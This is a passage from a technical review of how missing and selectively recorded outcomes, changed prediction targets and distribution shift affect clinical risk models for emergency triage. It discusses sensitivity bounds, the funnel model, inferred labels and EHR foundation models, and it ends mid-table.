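Without assumptions about the hidden outcomes, the range of possible error rates can be too wide to be useful. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which 25% of outcomes are recorded, half of them 1 and half 0, and the features do not distinguish one person from another. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong in half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%.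 If every hidden outcome is 1, the figures are reversed. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which model is better.

Mansouri narrows the range with a limit, Γ, on how much the odds of the outcome can differ between recorded and hidden cases with the same features. If the recorded risk is p, then

lowest hidden risk = p / (p + Γ(1 − p))

highest hidden risk = Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

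With Γ = 1, the hidden and recorded risks are equal. With Γ = 2, if the recorded risk is 50%, the hidden risk could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Mansouri applies these limits to the average loss among the worst-predicted cases, but they also give a range for AUROC. Suppose half of the untested patients have a high score and half have a low score, and the risk among tested patients is 20% for those with a high score and 10% for those with a low score.

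| Γ | Hidden risk, high score | Hidden risk, low score | AUROC among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 14% to 27% | 7% to 14% | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 5% to 18% | 0.43 to 0.73 |

When Γ is above 1.5, a reversed ranking is also consistent with the data. Choosing the right value of Γ requires medical knowledge or additional outcomes, because it cannot be determined from the recorded outcomes. It may need to be large. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, among patients with a normal ECG, the odds of disease were about 19 times as high for those who were tested as for those who were not.

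Retrieving some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range. Mansouri shows that it is best to start with the outcomes whose possible risks vary most and that most affect the loss, relative to the cost of retrieving them. In a test on loans with known repayments, retrieving about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, whereas retrieving them at random removed 16%. A hospital could use the same rule to decide which discharged patients to telephone.

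Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, avoid having to choose Γ. They ask how badly a model trained at one hospital could do in a wider population. Some of the reasons people end up in the hospital's data, such as income, are known in detail for both groups. For others, such as disability, the researchers have the hospital's records but only summary figures for the population. The bound reweights patients by the known reasons, then multiplies the loss for each combination of features and outcome by

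highest frequency of the combination in any subgroup / its overall frequency

If a combination occurs in 6% of disabled patients, 2% of the others and 3% overall, the factor is 6% divided by 3%, or 2. The bound can be too pessimistic because it may use the worst subgroup for every combination at once, but Liu and colleagues found it close to the true loss in simulations and in tests on real records, including MIMIC-IV. The method requires the hospital's data to include every reason for selection, so it does not cover selection based on a doctor's unrecorded impression.

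### Deaths and return visits after discharge

State death registers and emergency department records of return visits capture some outcomes for patients who went home. These sources can replace assumptions with data, but they change the target again. A patient who leaves hospital for a hospice and dies ten days later counts as a survivor if the target is death in hospital, but as a death if the target is death within 30 days. A patient who dies in hospital on day 45 counts as a death only under the first target.

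Discharged patients also receive different care from admitted patients, so deaths after discharge reflect the risk of going home. That is closer to what a triage nurse needs to know about a patient who might not be admitted. Return visits are a weaker substitute because they depend on whether patients can and want to come back to the same hospital, and a patient who dies at home without returning is counted as a success.

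Follow-up may also cover only some patients. *Patterns and predictors of short term death after emergency department discharge* (Gabayan, Derose and colleagues, 2011) examined deaths within seven days of discharge at 12 hospitals in one health system. The study excluded patients who were not members of the system and those in hospice care.

Three AUROCs for the same model would help to separate the effects of a new target from those of new patients.

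| Patients | Outcome | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Death in hospital | – |
| Admitted | Death within 30 days | Target |
| Sent home | Death within 30 days | Patients and their care |

### The date of death in MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-IV can be used for this comparison because it identifies each patient the same way in the emergency tables and the wider database. The curators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the time from an emergency visit to a death.

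The main uncertainty is which deaths the curators kept. The documentation by Johnson and colleagues gives the limit as one year after a patient's last hospital discharge, but the notes for version 3.0, released in July 2024, give it as one year after discharge from the hospital or the emergency department. The difference matters for the 141,175 patients (39%) who were only ever seen in the emergency department. It also matters for a patient who died two days after an emergency visit but whose last hospital stay was three years earlier, because under the narrower rule the death would be missing and the patient would appear to have survived. A researcher should use version 3.0 or later and check whether deaths among patients who were never admitted continue for a full year after their last visit.

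MIMIC's state records cover only Massachusetts, so deaths elsewhere may be missing. Late reporting should be a smaller problem, because the curators collected the records two years after the last discharge in the database.

Other researchers already use recorded deaths after discharge. *CURA* (2026) predicts death within seven days of leaving the hospital, which followed 0.88% of about 323,000 stays, but it covers only inpatients. *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) is closer to triage. It uses 121,195 emergency visits with an ECG in the first 90 minutes and predicts death over periods from 24 hours to a year. Its best model had an average AUROC of 0.91 over 15 outcomes, including death, intensive care and cardiac arrest. This average does not show how well the model ranks the patients who went home. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-MDS-ED*,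 the data set released by Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), includes the number of days from admission to death, so other researchers could calculate a separate AUROC for those patients.

There should be enough deaths for a useful test. In the Medicare study by Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues, 0.12% of visits that ended with the patient going home were followed by a death within a week. At that rate, the 241,632 such visits in the Boston data would include about 290 deaths. The Boston rate could be lower because many of the patients are younger, or higher because some have terminal illnesses that the Medicare study excluded. With 290 deaths, the margin of error for a model that ranks patients at random would be about 0.03 on either side of 0.5. With 100 deaths it would be about 0.06, still small enough to detect a clear reversal. Researchers would have to decide how to count repeat visits,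 because a patient who came three times in the last month of life could otherwise be counted as three deaths.

Researchers could use the same deaths to test the funnel model of Sadhuka and colleagues, which puts the threshold for hospital admission at a 0.3% to 0.4% risk of death. If clinicians judge risk correctly, the death rate among patients they send home should be below that level, at least over a period as short as a typical hospital stay. A higher rate would mean the estimated threshold is too low or clinicians underestimate the risk to some patients they discharge.

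## Training methods for several outcomes and missing labels

A hospital that cannot retrieve its missing outcomes can still train a model that accounts for them. Sadhuka and colleagues designed their funnel model to do this. It learns from every visit, including those where the patient was sent home, because that decision suggests that a clinician judged the risk to be low.

### How the funnel model works

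The model calculates an average risk of death, φ, from a patient's recorded features, using the logistic regression formula. Clinicians also notice things that nobody records, so the model treats the clinician's estimate of the risk, p, as a random draw from a distribution with mean φ.

The distribution comes from research on policing. It assumes that the clinician sees a signal x, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 among patients who will survive and on δ among those who will die. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule turns the signal into a risk:

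p / (1 − p) = φ / (1 − φ) × e^(δx − δ²/2)

If δ is 0, the signal carries no information and p equals φ for everyone. The larger δ is, the more the clinician knows beyond the record.

The clinician then sends a patient home if p is below the hospital threshold, to an ICU if it is above the intensive care threshold, and to a ward if it is in between. Suppose 100,000 patients have identical records and an average risk of 1%, with δ set to 1 and the thresholds set to 0.4% and 5%.

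| Decision | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 33,380 | 77 | 0.2% |
| Ward | 64,936 | 798 | 1.2% |
| Intensive care | 1,684 | 125 | 7.4% |

A model trained only on admitted patients would estimate a risk of 1.4% for this record, which is too high for the whole group and six times the actual risk for the patients who went home.

Once a patient is on a ward, the hospital knows their age. The model recalculates φ and draws a new estimate, and the patient moves to intensive care if it is above the ICU threshold. Each visit therefore follows one of four paths, and the model gives each path a probability. Below, p₁ is the estimate in the emergency department and p₂ is the estimate on the ward. "Outcome" means death or survival, whichever occurred.

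| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Home | P(p₁ < hospital threshold) |
| Straight to ICU | P(p₁ ≥ ICU threshold) × P(outcome, given p₁ ≥ ICU threshold) |
| Ward only | P(p₁ between the thresholds) × P(p₂ < ICU threshold) × P(outcome, given p₂ < ICU threshold) |
| Ward, then ICU | P(p₁ between the thresholds) × P(p₂ ≥ ICU threshold) × P(outcome, given p₂ ≥ ICU threshold) |

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities for all visits. Fitting the model means finding the feature weights, thresholds and values of δ that make the observed paths and deaths jointly probable. The same feature weights have to explain both the clinicians' decisions and the deaths. Sadhuka and colleagues use a sampling method that produces many plausible sets of values, and how much each value varies across these sets shows how uncertain its estimate is.

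The method was tested on 1,000 simulated data sets with known weights. The funnel model's feature weights were off by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.21 for the best logistic regression, and its constant was off by 0.16, compared with 0.69. The simulated clinicians followed the model's assumptions exactly, so these results confirm only that the fitting works when those assumptions hold.

### Estimated thresholds for women and men

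The thresholds in the Boston data are the study's main medical result. The table gives them as risks of death, with 95% intervals.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital threshold | 0.43% (0.39–0.47%) | 0.32% (0.28–0.36%) |
| ICU threshold | 5.1% (4.8–5.3%) | 4.5% (4.3–4.7%) |
| Visits leading to hospital | 46% | 52% |
| Visits leading to intensive care | 5.7% | 8.0% |

By these estimates, a woman had to be at slightly higher risk than a man before clinicians admitted her. Triage nurses also gave women an urgency level about 0.03 lower on the five-level scale than men at the same estimated risk. The researchers also fitted the model by race and found the highest thresholds for Asian patients, at 0.8% for hospital admission and 6.4% for intensive care. In the other three groups, the intensive care threshold was between 3.7% and 4.7%.

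Sadhuka and colleagues stress that the differences between women and men are small and that the model can't explain them. Clinicians may be biased, but women may also arrive more often when the ICU is full, or differ from men in insurance or in illnesses that the model leaves out.

Another possible explanation is that the model assumes admission depends only on the risk of death, while clinicians also consider how much treatment would help. If more men arrive with heart attacks that intensive care can treat, clinicians might admit men at a lower risk of death even though they apply the same rule to everyone. The model would then estimate a lower threshold for men. The 95% intervals do not cover this kind of error, because they are calculated as if the model's assumptions were true.

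### Ranking and calibration in the funnel model

The funnel model is hardly better at ranking real patients than a logistic regression trained on ICU admission. This may be because all 425,087 visits include a decision but only about 4,600 include a recorded death, so the decisions probably determine most of the shared weights.

The estimated effect of age is consistent with this explanation. For an increase in age of one standard deviation, perhaps 20 years, the funnel model gives only 26% higher odds of death for men and 11% for women. In the point scores by Hong and colleagues, old age greatly raises the score for death but slightly lowers the score for intensive care, so a single weight for age has to fall between the two.

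The clearer gain is in calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.02. A much simpler correction may achieve the same for recorded outcomes. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had an ECE of 0.286 for death in hospital. They adjusted two numbers in the formula for its predicted risks, using 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes, which reduced the ECE to 0.007 without changing the ranking. Sadhuka and colleagues did not recalibrate their logistic regressions this way, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain requires a funnel.

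However, recalibration needs outcomes, and none are recorded for patients who went home. The funnel model can still estimate their risk, and its error was small in the simulation. On real patients, this estimate depends on the assumption that clinicians admit by risk of death alone. Someone with advanced cancer who chooses to die at home would count as low-risk because they were not admitted. Their death would never enter the data, so the error could not be detected from the data.

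Another weakness is that the funnel model draws a new estimate on the ward, with an average of φ, without using what the clinician saw at triage. In the illustration, ward patients die more often than the average for their record (1.2% against 1%) because the clinician saw a warning sign at the door. In the model, unrecorded signs at triage can raise the death rate of patients who go straight to intensive care, but not of those who go to a ward first. The simulated patients follow the same rule, so the simulation could not reveal any resulting error.

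### Known prevalence and limits on testing decisions

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, had already developed a model that allows for other motives. Pierson is also an author of the funnel study. Their model covers a single decision, whether to test a patient for a disease, and has three parts:

r = weighted sum of recorded features + Z

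P(disease) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

P(test) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αr + d)))

Z stands for what the doctor sees but nobody records, and it affects both the disease and the test. The number α sets how strongly testing follows risk. The term d is a weighted sum of features that affect testing for reasons other than risk, such as a screening policy or poor access to care.

This freedom makes the model hard to fit. If doctors rarely test a certain group, its members may be at low risk or the doctors may be neglecting them, and it is hard to tell which from the test results alone. The researchers therefore add two constraints based on outside knowledge. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the population that has the disease, which public health studies often estimate. The expertise constraint sets some of the weights in d to zero. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that a woman's height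 affects her chance of a cancer test only through her risk of cancer.

A standard identity shows why this helps. For any two unknown quantities a and b in the model,

variance of a = average variance of a once b is known + variance of the expected value of a as b changes

The last term can't be negative, so on average, fixing b never increases the uncertainty about a, and it reduces that uncertainty whenever the two are related. In 200 simulated data sets, both constraints generally gave narrower intervals and more accurate estimates. As with the funnel model, the simulated data followed the model's own assumptions.

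The researchers then applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers set the prevalence for all the women at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested.

Britain invites women to screening from age 50, so a younger woman who has a mammogram often has a particular reason for it. Without this constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. Adding the constraint removed the fall. Reweighting the tested women by their chance of being tested did not, as Balachandar and colleagues also found, because the weights do not account for untested women being healthier.

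Some of the untested women returned for later visits, so the model's predictions could be checked against the diagnoses they reported. In the fifth of these women with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% reported a later cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The model's AUROC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women, compared with 0.60 in both groups for a model that counted every untested woman as healthy. The improvement is modest, but established breast cancer scores with similar features have AUROCs of only 0.59 and 0.62. The check covers only women who returned, and a later diagnosis is not quite the same outcome as a cancer that a test would have found during the study.

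For triage, the method would need a known rate for the missing outcome. A death register could supply the rate of death within 30 days of an emergency visit, but not the share of discharged patients who would have died in hospital if admitted, which no register records because nobody observes it. The funnel model extended this line of work to several successive decisions, but it includes neither the prevalence constraint nor the term for motives other than risk. Adding both would be a natural next step.

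### Inferring the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, address the common shortcut of counting untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another, this shortcut makes the less-tested group look healthier than it is. Their method replaces the assumed healthy labels with estimates and refines those estimates in rounds.

It begins with a model of disease trained on tested patients and a separate model of each patient's chance of being tested. Each untested patient then receives the current predicted risk as a provisional label, for instance 0.30 instead of 0 or 1, while tested patients keep their real results. The disease model then trains again on everyone. The two steps alternate until the predictions settle. The quantity it minimises for each patient is

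error of score against label + label × error of (score × chance of test) against recorded result

Untested patients have a recorded result of 0, so the second part lowers their scores, especially where a test was likely. With a provisional label of 0.30, the best score in the next round is 0.24 if the chance of a test was 90%, but 0.29 if it was 10%. This counteracts the way frequent testing tends to make a group look sicker.

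The formula counts each positive test twice, which distorts calibration. If doctors test everyone with a given record and 10% have the disease, the best score is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.18. This matters less for AUROC and differences between groups, which Chang and Wiens use to judge their models, but a hospital that used the scores as risk estimates would have to recalibrate them.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients and were twice as likely to test patients in the group whose disease rate was half the other group's. The simulations varied how the disease depended on the features.

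| Training method | Median AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Inferred labels | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median of only 0.657. In the typical case, inferring their labels did slightly worse than ignoring these patients, but it avoided the worst failures.

Chang and Wiens also used 5,301 records from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the sepsis labels as correct and then hid some of them according to invented testing rules. The median AUROC was 0.620 with inferred labels, 0.593 with the next best method, and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. Inferring labels therefore recovered most of the performance lost to missing labels, although predictions were weak even with complete labels.

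All of this assumes that the recorded features contain everything relevant to the disease that doctors use when they order tests. The invented rules satisfied this assumption by design. It fails when a doctor orders a test because of slurred speech or grey skin that isn't recorded, and the first round then starts from a model that is already wrong for untested patients.

The later experiment by Sadhuka and colleagues gives mixed evidence on the shortcut of counting discharged patients as survivors. It gave the lowest AUROC of the three logistic regressions in the Boston data, but in their simulation it ranked censored patients slightly better than training on recorded deaths alone. They did not test the method of inferring labels.

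### Models of whole patient records

Recent models such as ETHOS, described in *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, take a different approach to predicting several outcomes. Its developers converted the records of nearly 300,000 Boston patients into chronological sequences of short codes, with one to seven codes for each event. This produced 357 million codes, and the developers kept a tenth of the patients for testing. ETHOS was trained only to predict the next code. To estimate a patient's risk, it generates at least 100 possible continuations of the record. If 12 of 100 contain a death, the estimated risk of death is 12%. The same continuations also give the risk of intensive care or a long stay.

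MedJev, by Lee and colleagues, is a language model that receives a patient's record as text together with a question, such as whether this visit will end in admission. Its training used no labels for these outcomes. For each outcome, the table compares both models with the best model in the same study trained for that outcome alone.

| Model | Outcome | Time of prediction | AUROC | Best separate model |
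|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | Hospital admission | Triage | 0.912 | 0.846 |
| ETHOS | Death or ICU within 12 hours | Triage | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| ETHOS | Return within 72 hours | Leaving the department | 0.740 | 0.698 |
| ETHOS | Death in hospital | Hospital admission | 0.936 | 0.887 |
| ETHOS | ICU admission | Hospital admission | 0.927 | 0.918 |
| MedJev | Hospital admission | Triage | 0.745 | 0.809 |
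| MedJev | Death in hospital | 24 hours after admission | 0.926 | 0.902 |

ETHOS ranks the same admitted patients well for both death and intensive care, which is possible because it calculates a separate risk for each. A patient near the end of life can have a high risk of death but a low chance of going to intensive care, and a single score cannot represent both. Models that calculate separate risks therefore avoid the failure that comes from reusing a ranking for death to predict another outcome.

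MedJev's results suggest that predictions of some outcomes transfer between hospitals better than others. It predicted death better than a model trained on local deaths, but predicted admission worse than one trained on local admissions. Signs of approaching death are much the same everywhere, whereas admission also depends on a hospital's habits and its supply of beds. The result for death may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Lee and colleagues adapted it on clinical notes from the same Boston database. If those included notes about the test patients, the model may have been trained on text that revealed how some stays ended.

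The ETHOS result for admission should also be treated with caution, because ETHOS takes race and marital status from MIMIC's table of hospital stays, which has no entry for patients who never had one. Race is unknown for 128,121 patients, and about 119,000 never had a hospital stay, so the two groups probably overlap almost completely. The model can therefore use unknown race at triage to predict that the visit will end without admission. Lee and colleagues removed such fields from a similar task, predicting admission two hours after arrival. Repeating the ETHOS test without these fields would show how much of its lead remains.

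None of these results covers deaths among patients who went home. ETHOS and MedJev predict in-hospital death only for patients already in hospital. *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026) does the same for death and intensive care, and its predictions stop when the patient leaves. The high AUROCs were therefore measured on patients whose outcomes hospitals routinely record.

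The training data have the same gaps, so each model needs a rule for records that end early. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) describes a model that generates 50 continuations per patient, discarding and replacing any that end too early. Suppose 10 of 100 continuations contain the outcome, 50 do not and 40 end too early. The estimated risk is then 10 / 60, or 17%. This is correct only if the outcome is as common in the 40 discarded continuations as in the other 60. The estimate would be too low if records often end because the patient died elsewhere.

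More data do not necessarily solve this. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) uses a very large American database from the software company Epic, but reports fewer recorded diagnoses of the autoimmune disease lupus than expected. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, warns that recorded events reflect access to care, monitoring and clinicians' behaviour as well as the course of a disease. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model can learn such recording habits as if they were medical facts, and correcting this is hard because the habits enter at many stages.

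ETHOS could still help with the missing deaths. Its training data include the dates of death in MIMIC's patient table, which cover some deaths after discharge, so researchers could use it to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of going home. They would need to generate many more than 100 continuations per patient. Otherwise, most discharged patients would tie at an estimated risk of zero, as can happen with votes in a random forest.

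### Choosing a training target

If a hospital can obtain the outcome it cares about for every patient, it should usually train its model on that outcome, even when cases are few. In the earlier example of four kinds of patients, a model trained on deaths could lose up to 0.18 in AUROC from lack of data before ranking by ICU risk became better. For triage, a suitable target might be death within 30 days, with dates from a death register.

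Labels for in-hospital death are easier to obtain but cover fewer people. Solaiman and colleagues chose in-hospital death as their main target because hospitals document it routinely, and kept ICU transfer as a contrasting outcome. The documentation is good for admitted patients, but a triage model also has to rank patients who will go home.

A better-recorded outcome can be the right choice if it depends on nearly the same risk and is recorded for the patients whom the other outcome misses. In Sadhuka and colleagues' simulation, ICU admission met both conditions and was the better target. Schubert and colleagues did something similar by training on the forms of a disease that the available test could detect. Developers can partly check whether two outcomes depend on nearly the same risk by training a model on each and comparing how well the models rank admitted patients by risk of death.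 This check does not cover patients who went home.

Training on several outcomes works best when the model treats them separately. The critical outcome in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues merges deaths with early ICU transfers, and 84% of its cases did not end in death, so a model trained on it mostly learns to predict transfers. The funnel model makes separate predictions but uses shared weights, so the common outcome can still dominate the rare one. Models that estimate a separate risk for each outcome don't force this trade-off between outcomes, although the outcomes still share most of what the model learns.

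A triage nurse may still need one order in which to see patients. Developers can then combine the separate risks, for example as

priority = risk of death + w × risk of needing intensive care

Clinicians can debate the weight w and change it without retraining the model. In a merged outcome, the weight instead depends on how common each event was in the training data.

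## What target changes show about generalisation

Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data that trained a model and the data it later scores. To sort shifts into kinds, they split the joint probability of features and outcome into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

A covariate shift changes only p(x). If p(y | x) changes, patients with the same features have a different risk, which many researchers call a concept shift. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, name two common medical causes: hospitals treat patients differently, or an unrecorded risk factor, such as a genetic change, is more common in one place. Changing the target also changes p(y | x), even if the patients, hospital and treatment stay the same, because y now stands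 for a different event.

### Methods that hold the relation fixed

Most methods for coping with shift need p(y | x) to stay the same, at least for some of the features. Reweighting for patient mix depends on this, as do "domain generalisation" methods, which train on data from several hospitals and favour patterns that hold at all of them, in the hope that they will also hold at the next one.

These methods have a mixed record even when the target stays the same. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared them with ordinary training on pooled data, using intensive care records and chest X-rays, and found that none was consistently better. Small gains appeared in some tests where the researchers had added a misleading feature, and only when that feature was strongly correlated with the outcome in training.

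A method that finds every pattern that is stable across hospitals can still fail when the target changes. Old age predicts death at every hospital, so such a method would keep it. But in the point scores by Hong and colleagues, very old age slightly lowers the chance of intensive care. Even if a pattern holds for death in ten hospitals, that is no evidence that it holds for intensive care in any of them.

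Changes in p(y | x) are common outside medicine too. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 cases, mostly from census and traffic data, in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in a new place or period. In at least 80% of them, most of the loss came from a change in p(y | x). One model predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000 with 81.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for how well people speak English raised accuracy there to 79.7%. The relation between features and income had seemed to change because the data didn't include this feature, which affected income in both places.

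Adding features can't fix this problem when the target changes from death to intensive care admission. The extra features would help the model predict death more accurately, so it would give an even higher score to a patient near the end of life, who is likely to die but unlikely to go to intensive care.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, list "application to the wrong question" among the errors that developers can avoid. Their example is the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. The original researchers had openly assumed that low-risk patients would do about as well at home as in hospital. Lasko and colleagues object to later editing the effect of asthma by hand, because changing that one number leaves the model predicting survival with hospital care.

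### Detectors of unusual patients

Hospitals can check whether new patients resemble those in the training data. A simple way is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If its AUROC is 0.5, the groups look the same. The classifier needs no outcome data, so a hospital can run it as soon as the patients arrive.

The four kinds of patients in the earlier invented example show where this check fails. The model ranks them by their risk of death. In one test, the share of frail patients is 40% instead of 25%, and the outcome is still death. In another, the patients are the same as in training, but the outcome is intensive care.

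| Patients and outcome | AUROC for telling test from training patients | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, death | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| More frail patients, death | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Same patients, intensive care | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With enough patients, the check would raise an alarm over a loss of 0.04 and miss a loss of 0.25. A more sophisticated detector would do no better in the last row, because any detector that uses only the features gives the same results for the same patients, whichever outcome the hospital later looks at.

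The same applies to methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its own scores on new, unlabelled cases. The scores don't change with the target, so the estimate doesn't either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that these methods also fail under some ordinary shifts, on data sets in which a misleading attribute is strongly correlated with the category to be predicted. Detectors of unusual inputs also depend on how the underlying model was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that, across 56 image models, detection improved with model accuracy up to about 76%, then became slightly worse.

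Comparing outcomes as well as features can reveal a change of target. Bertsimas and colleagues studied six groups of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They measured the distance between groups using both the patients' features and whether the cancer returned. The further apart two groups were, the worse the calibration of a model trained on one and tested on the other (a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy). The drawback is that someone must first collect the outcomes, though Liu and colleagues found that even a small sample of labelled cases from the new setting helps a great deal.

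### The size of the losses

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) changed the hospital but kept the target fixed, which provides a comparison for studies that change the target. They used 311,400 intensive care stays from four databases, one from the Netherlands, one from Switzerland and two from the United States. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, then tested them on a database not used in training.

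The first two rows below compare a model trained on the test database with one trained on the other three. The remaining rows come from the kidney disease study described next, the sepsis study by Dutta and colleagues, and the heart study by Schubert and colleagues.

| What changed | Example | AUROC without the change | AUROC with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death, Boston | 0.86 | 0.83 |
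| Hospital | Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Hospital, features and label | Kidney disease, India to Boston | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Target | Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Target | Sepsis-3 to ASE | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Target | Revascularisation to cardiac events | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The ranges overlap, so a change of target isn't always worse than a change of hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues found the largest loss, 0.21, when they applied a Dutch model of kidney injury to American patients. But ordinary training on pooled data never gave an AUROC below 0.68 in their tests. Signs of a failing kidney indicate higher risk in both Amsterdam and Boston, even if their strength differs. After a change of target, a sign that indicated higher risk can indicate lower risk, and the AUROC can fall below 0.5 even though the model still predicts its own target well.

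A model's AUROC can also rise at a new hospital even though the model performs worse than one trained there. A sepsis model trained on one American database had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824. The imported model scored higher in Boston because the patients there were easier to rank.

Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five special training methods, and none consistently beat ordinary training. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in the larger American database.

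### A kidney disease model in a different population

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, May 2026) reports the largest fall in the table. Eniolade trained five models, including a random forest and a logistic regression, on data from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 held-out test patients, but only 0.48 to 0.58 on 97 patients from a public sample of the Boston data.

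Several things changed at once between the Indian and Boston data. Seven of the 24 features were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled each with a single typical value from the Indian data. Only 23.7% of the Boston patients had kidney disease. Eniolade had to define the disease in these patients with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. With 23 cases and 74 other patients, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.5 is about ±0.14.

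The failure is odd because the formula made creatinine, one of the models' features, largely determine the Boston patients' labels. Ranking those patients by creatinine alone should have given a high AUROC. A model that gave every Boston patient a risk of 100% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.763, and four of the five models had ECEs between 0.753 and 0.761. Those four must have given nearly every patient a score close to 1. This may explain the failure, since many tied scores would produce an AUROC near 0.5.

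Eniolade had also recalibrated the scores of four of the models with a method that replaces a smooth range of scores with a few distinct values, which makes ties more likely. The original scores might have ranked the patients better. The study therefore shows that a perfect internal test guarantees little, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a new population. Eniolade presents it as a stress test, not a formal validation. A detector of unusual patients would have caught this shift immediately, since seven features had the same value for every patient.

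### Accuracy in training conditions and elsewhere

Despite such failures, models that do better in training conditions usually do better elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests to large neural networks, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on new data from the training source and on data from a different source. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, stretching both scales to make differences near 0% and 100% easier to see.

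When models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lay almost exactly on a line. For satellite photos from later years, accuracy on the original data explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the new data (an R² of 0.984). For several new versions of a standard image collection, the figure was above 99%. Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking hardly changed. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

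A similar pattern exists in the kind of data hospitals keep. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 types of model on 15 tasks and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the original group and accuracy in a different group. In three of the hospital tasks (predicting death in intensive care, readmission and sepsis), accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points in a different group of patients. However, the correlation pools all 15 tasks, so it probably arises partly because a task that is hard in one group is also hard in another. It doesn't show that the best model for a given task in one group is also the best in another.

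None of these studies changed the target, and they measured accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, which is a poor guide to performance on rare outcomes. If two targets apply to the same patients, a model's accuracy on them can't differ by more than the share of patients whose two labels differ. In the counts by Xie and colleagues, the labels for death in hospital and early transfer to intensive care differ for 5.4% of visits. A model that predicts neither event for anyone is 99% accurate for death and 94% accurate for intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.5 for both. A plot of accuracies could therefore look reassuring even if the model failed to rank patients by risk.

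### When the relation fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. One was in Camelyon17, a data set for detecting tumours in images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

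In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues used the same images to retrain the last layer of ten neural networks many times, and recorded the accuracy after each round of training. Further training of a given network often raised its accuracy at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed this by comparing only finished models and plotting different networks together. Similar reversals appeared in four of five other data sets.

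The four kinds of patients show how changing the target can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose a model that predicts death learns to separate them one step at a time.

| What the model has learned | AUROC, death | AUROC, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minor cases are the safest | 0.64 | 0.67 |
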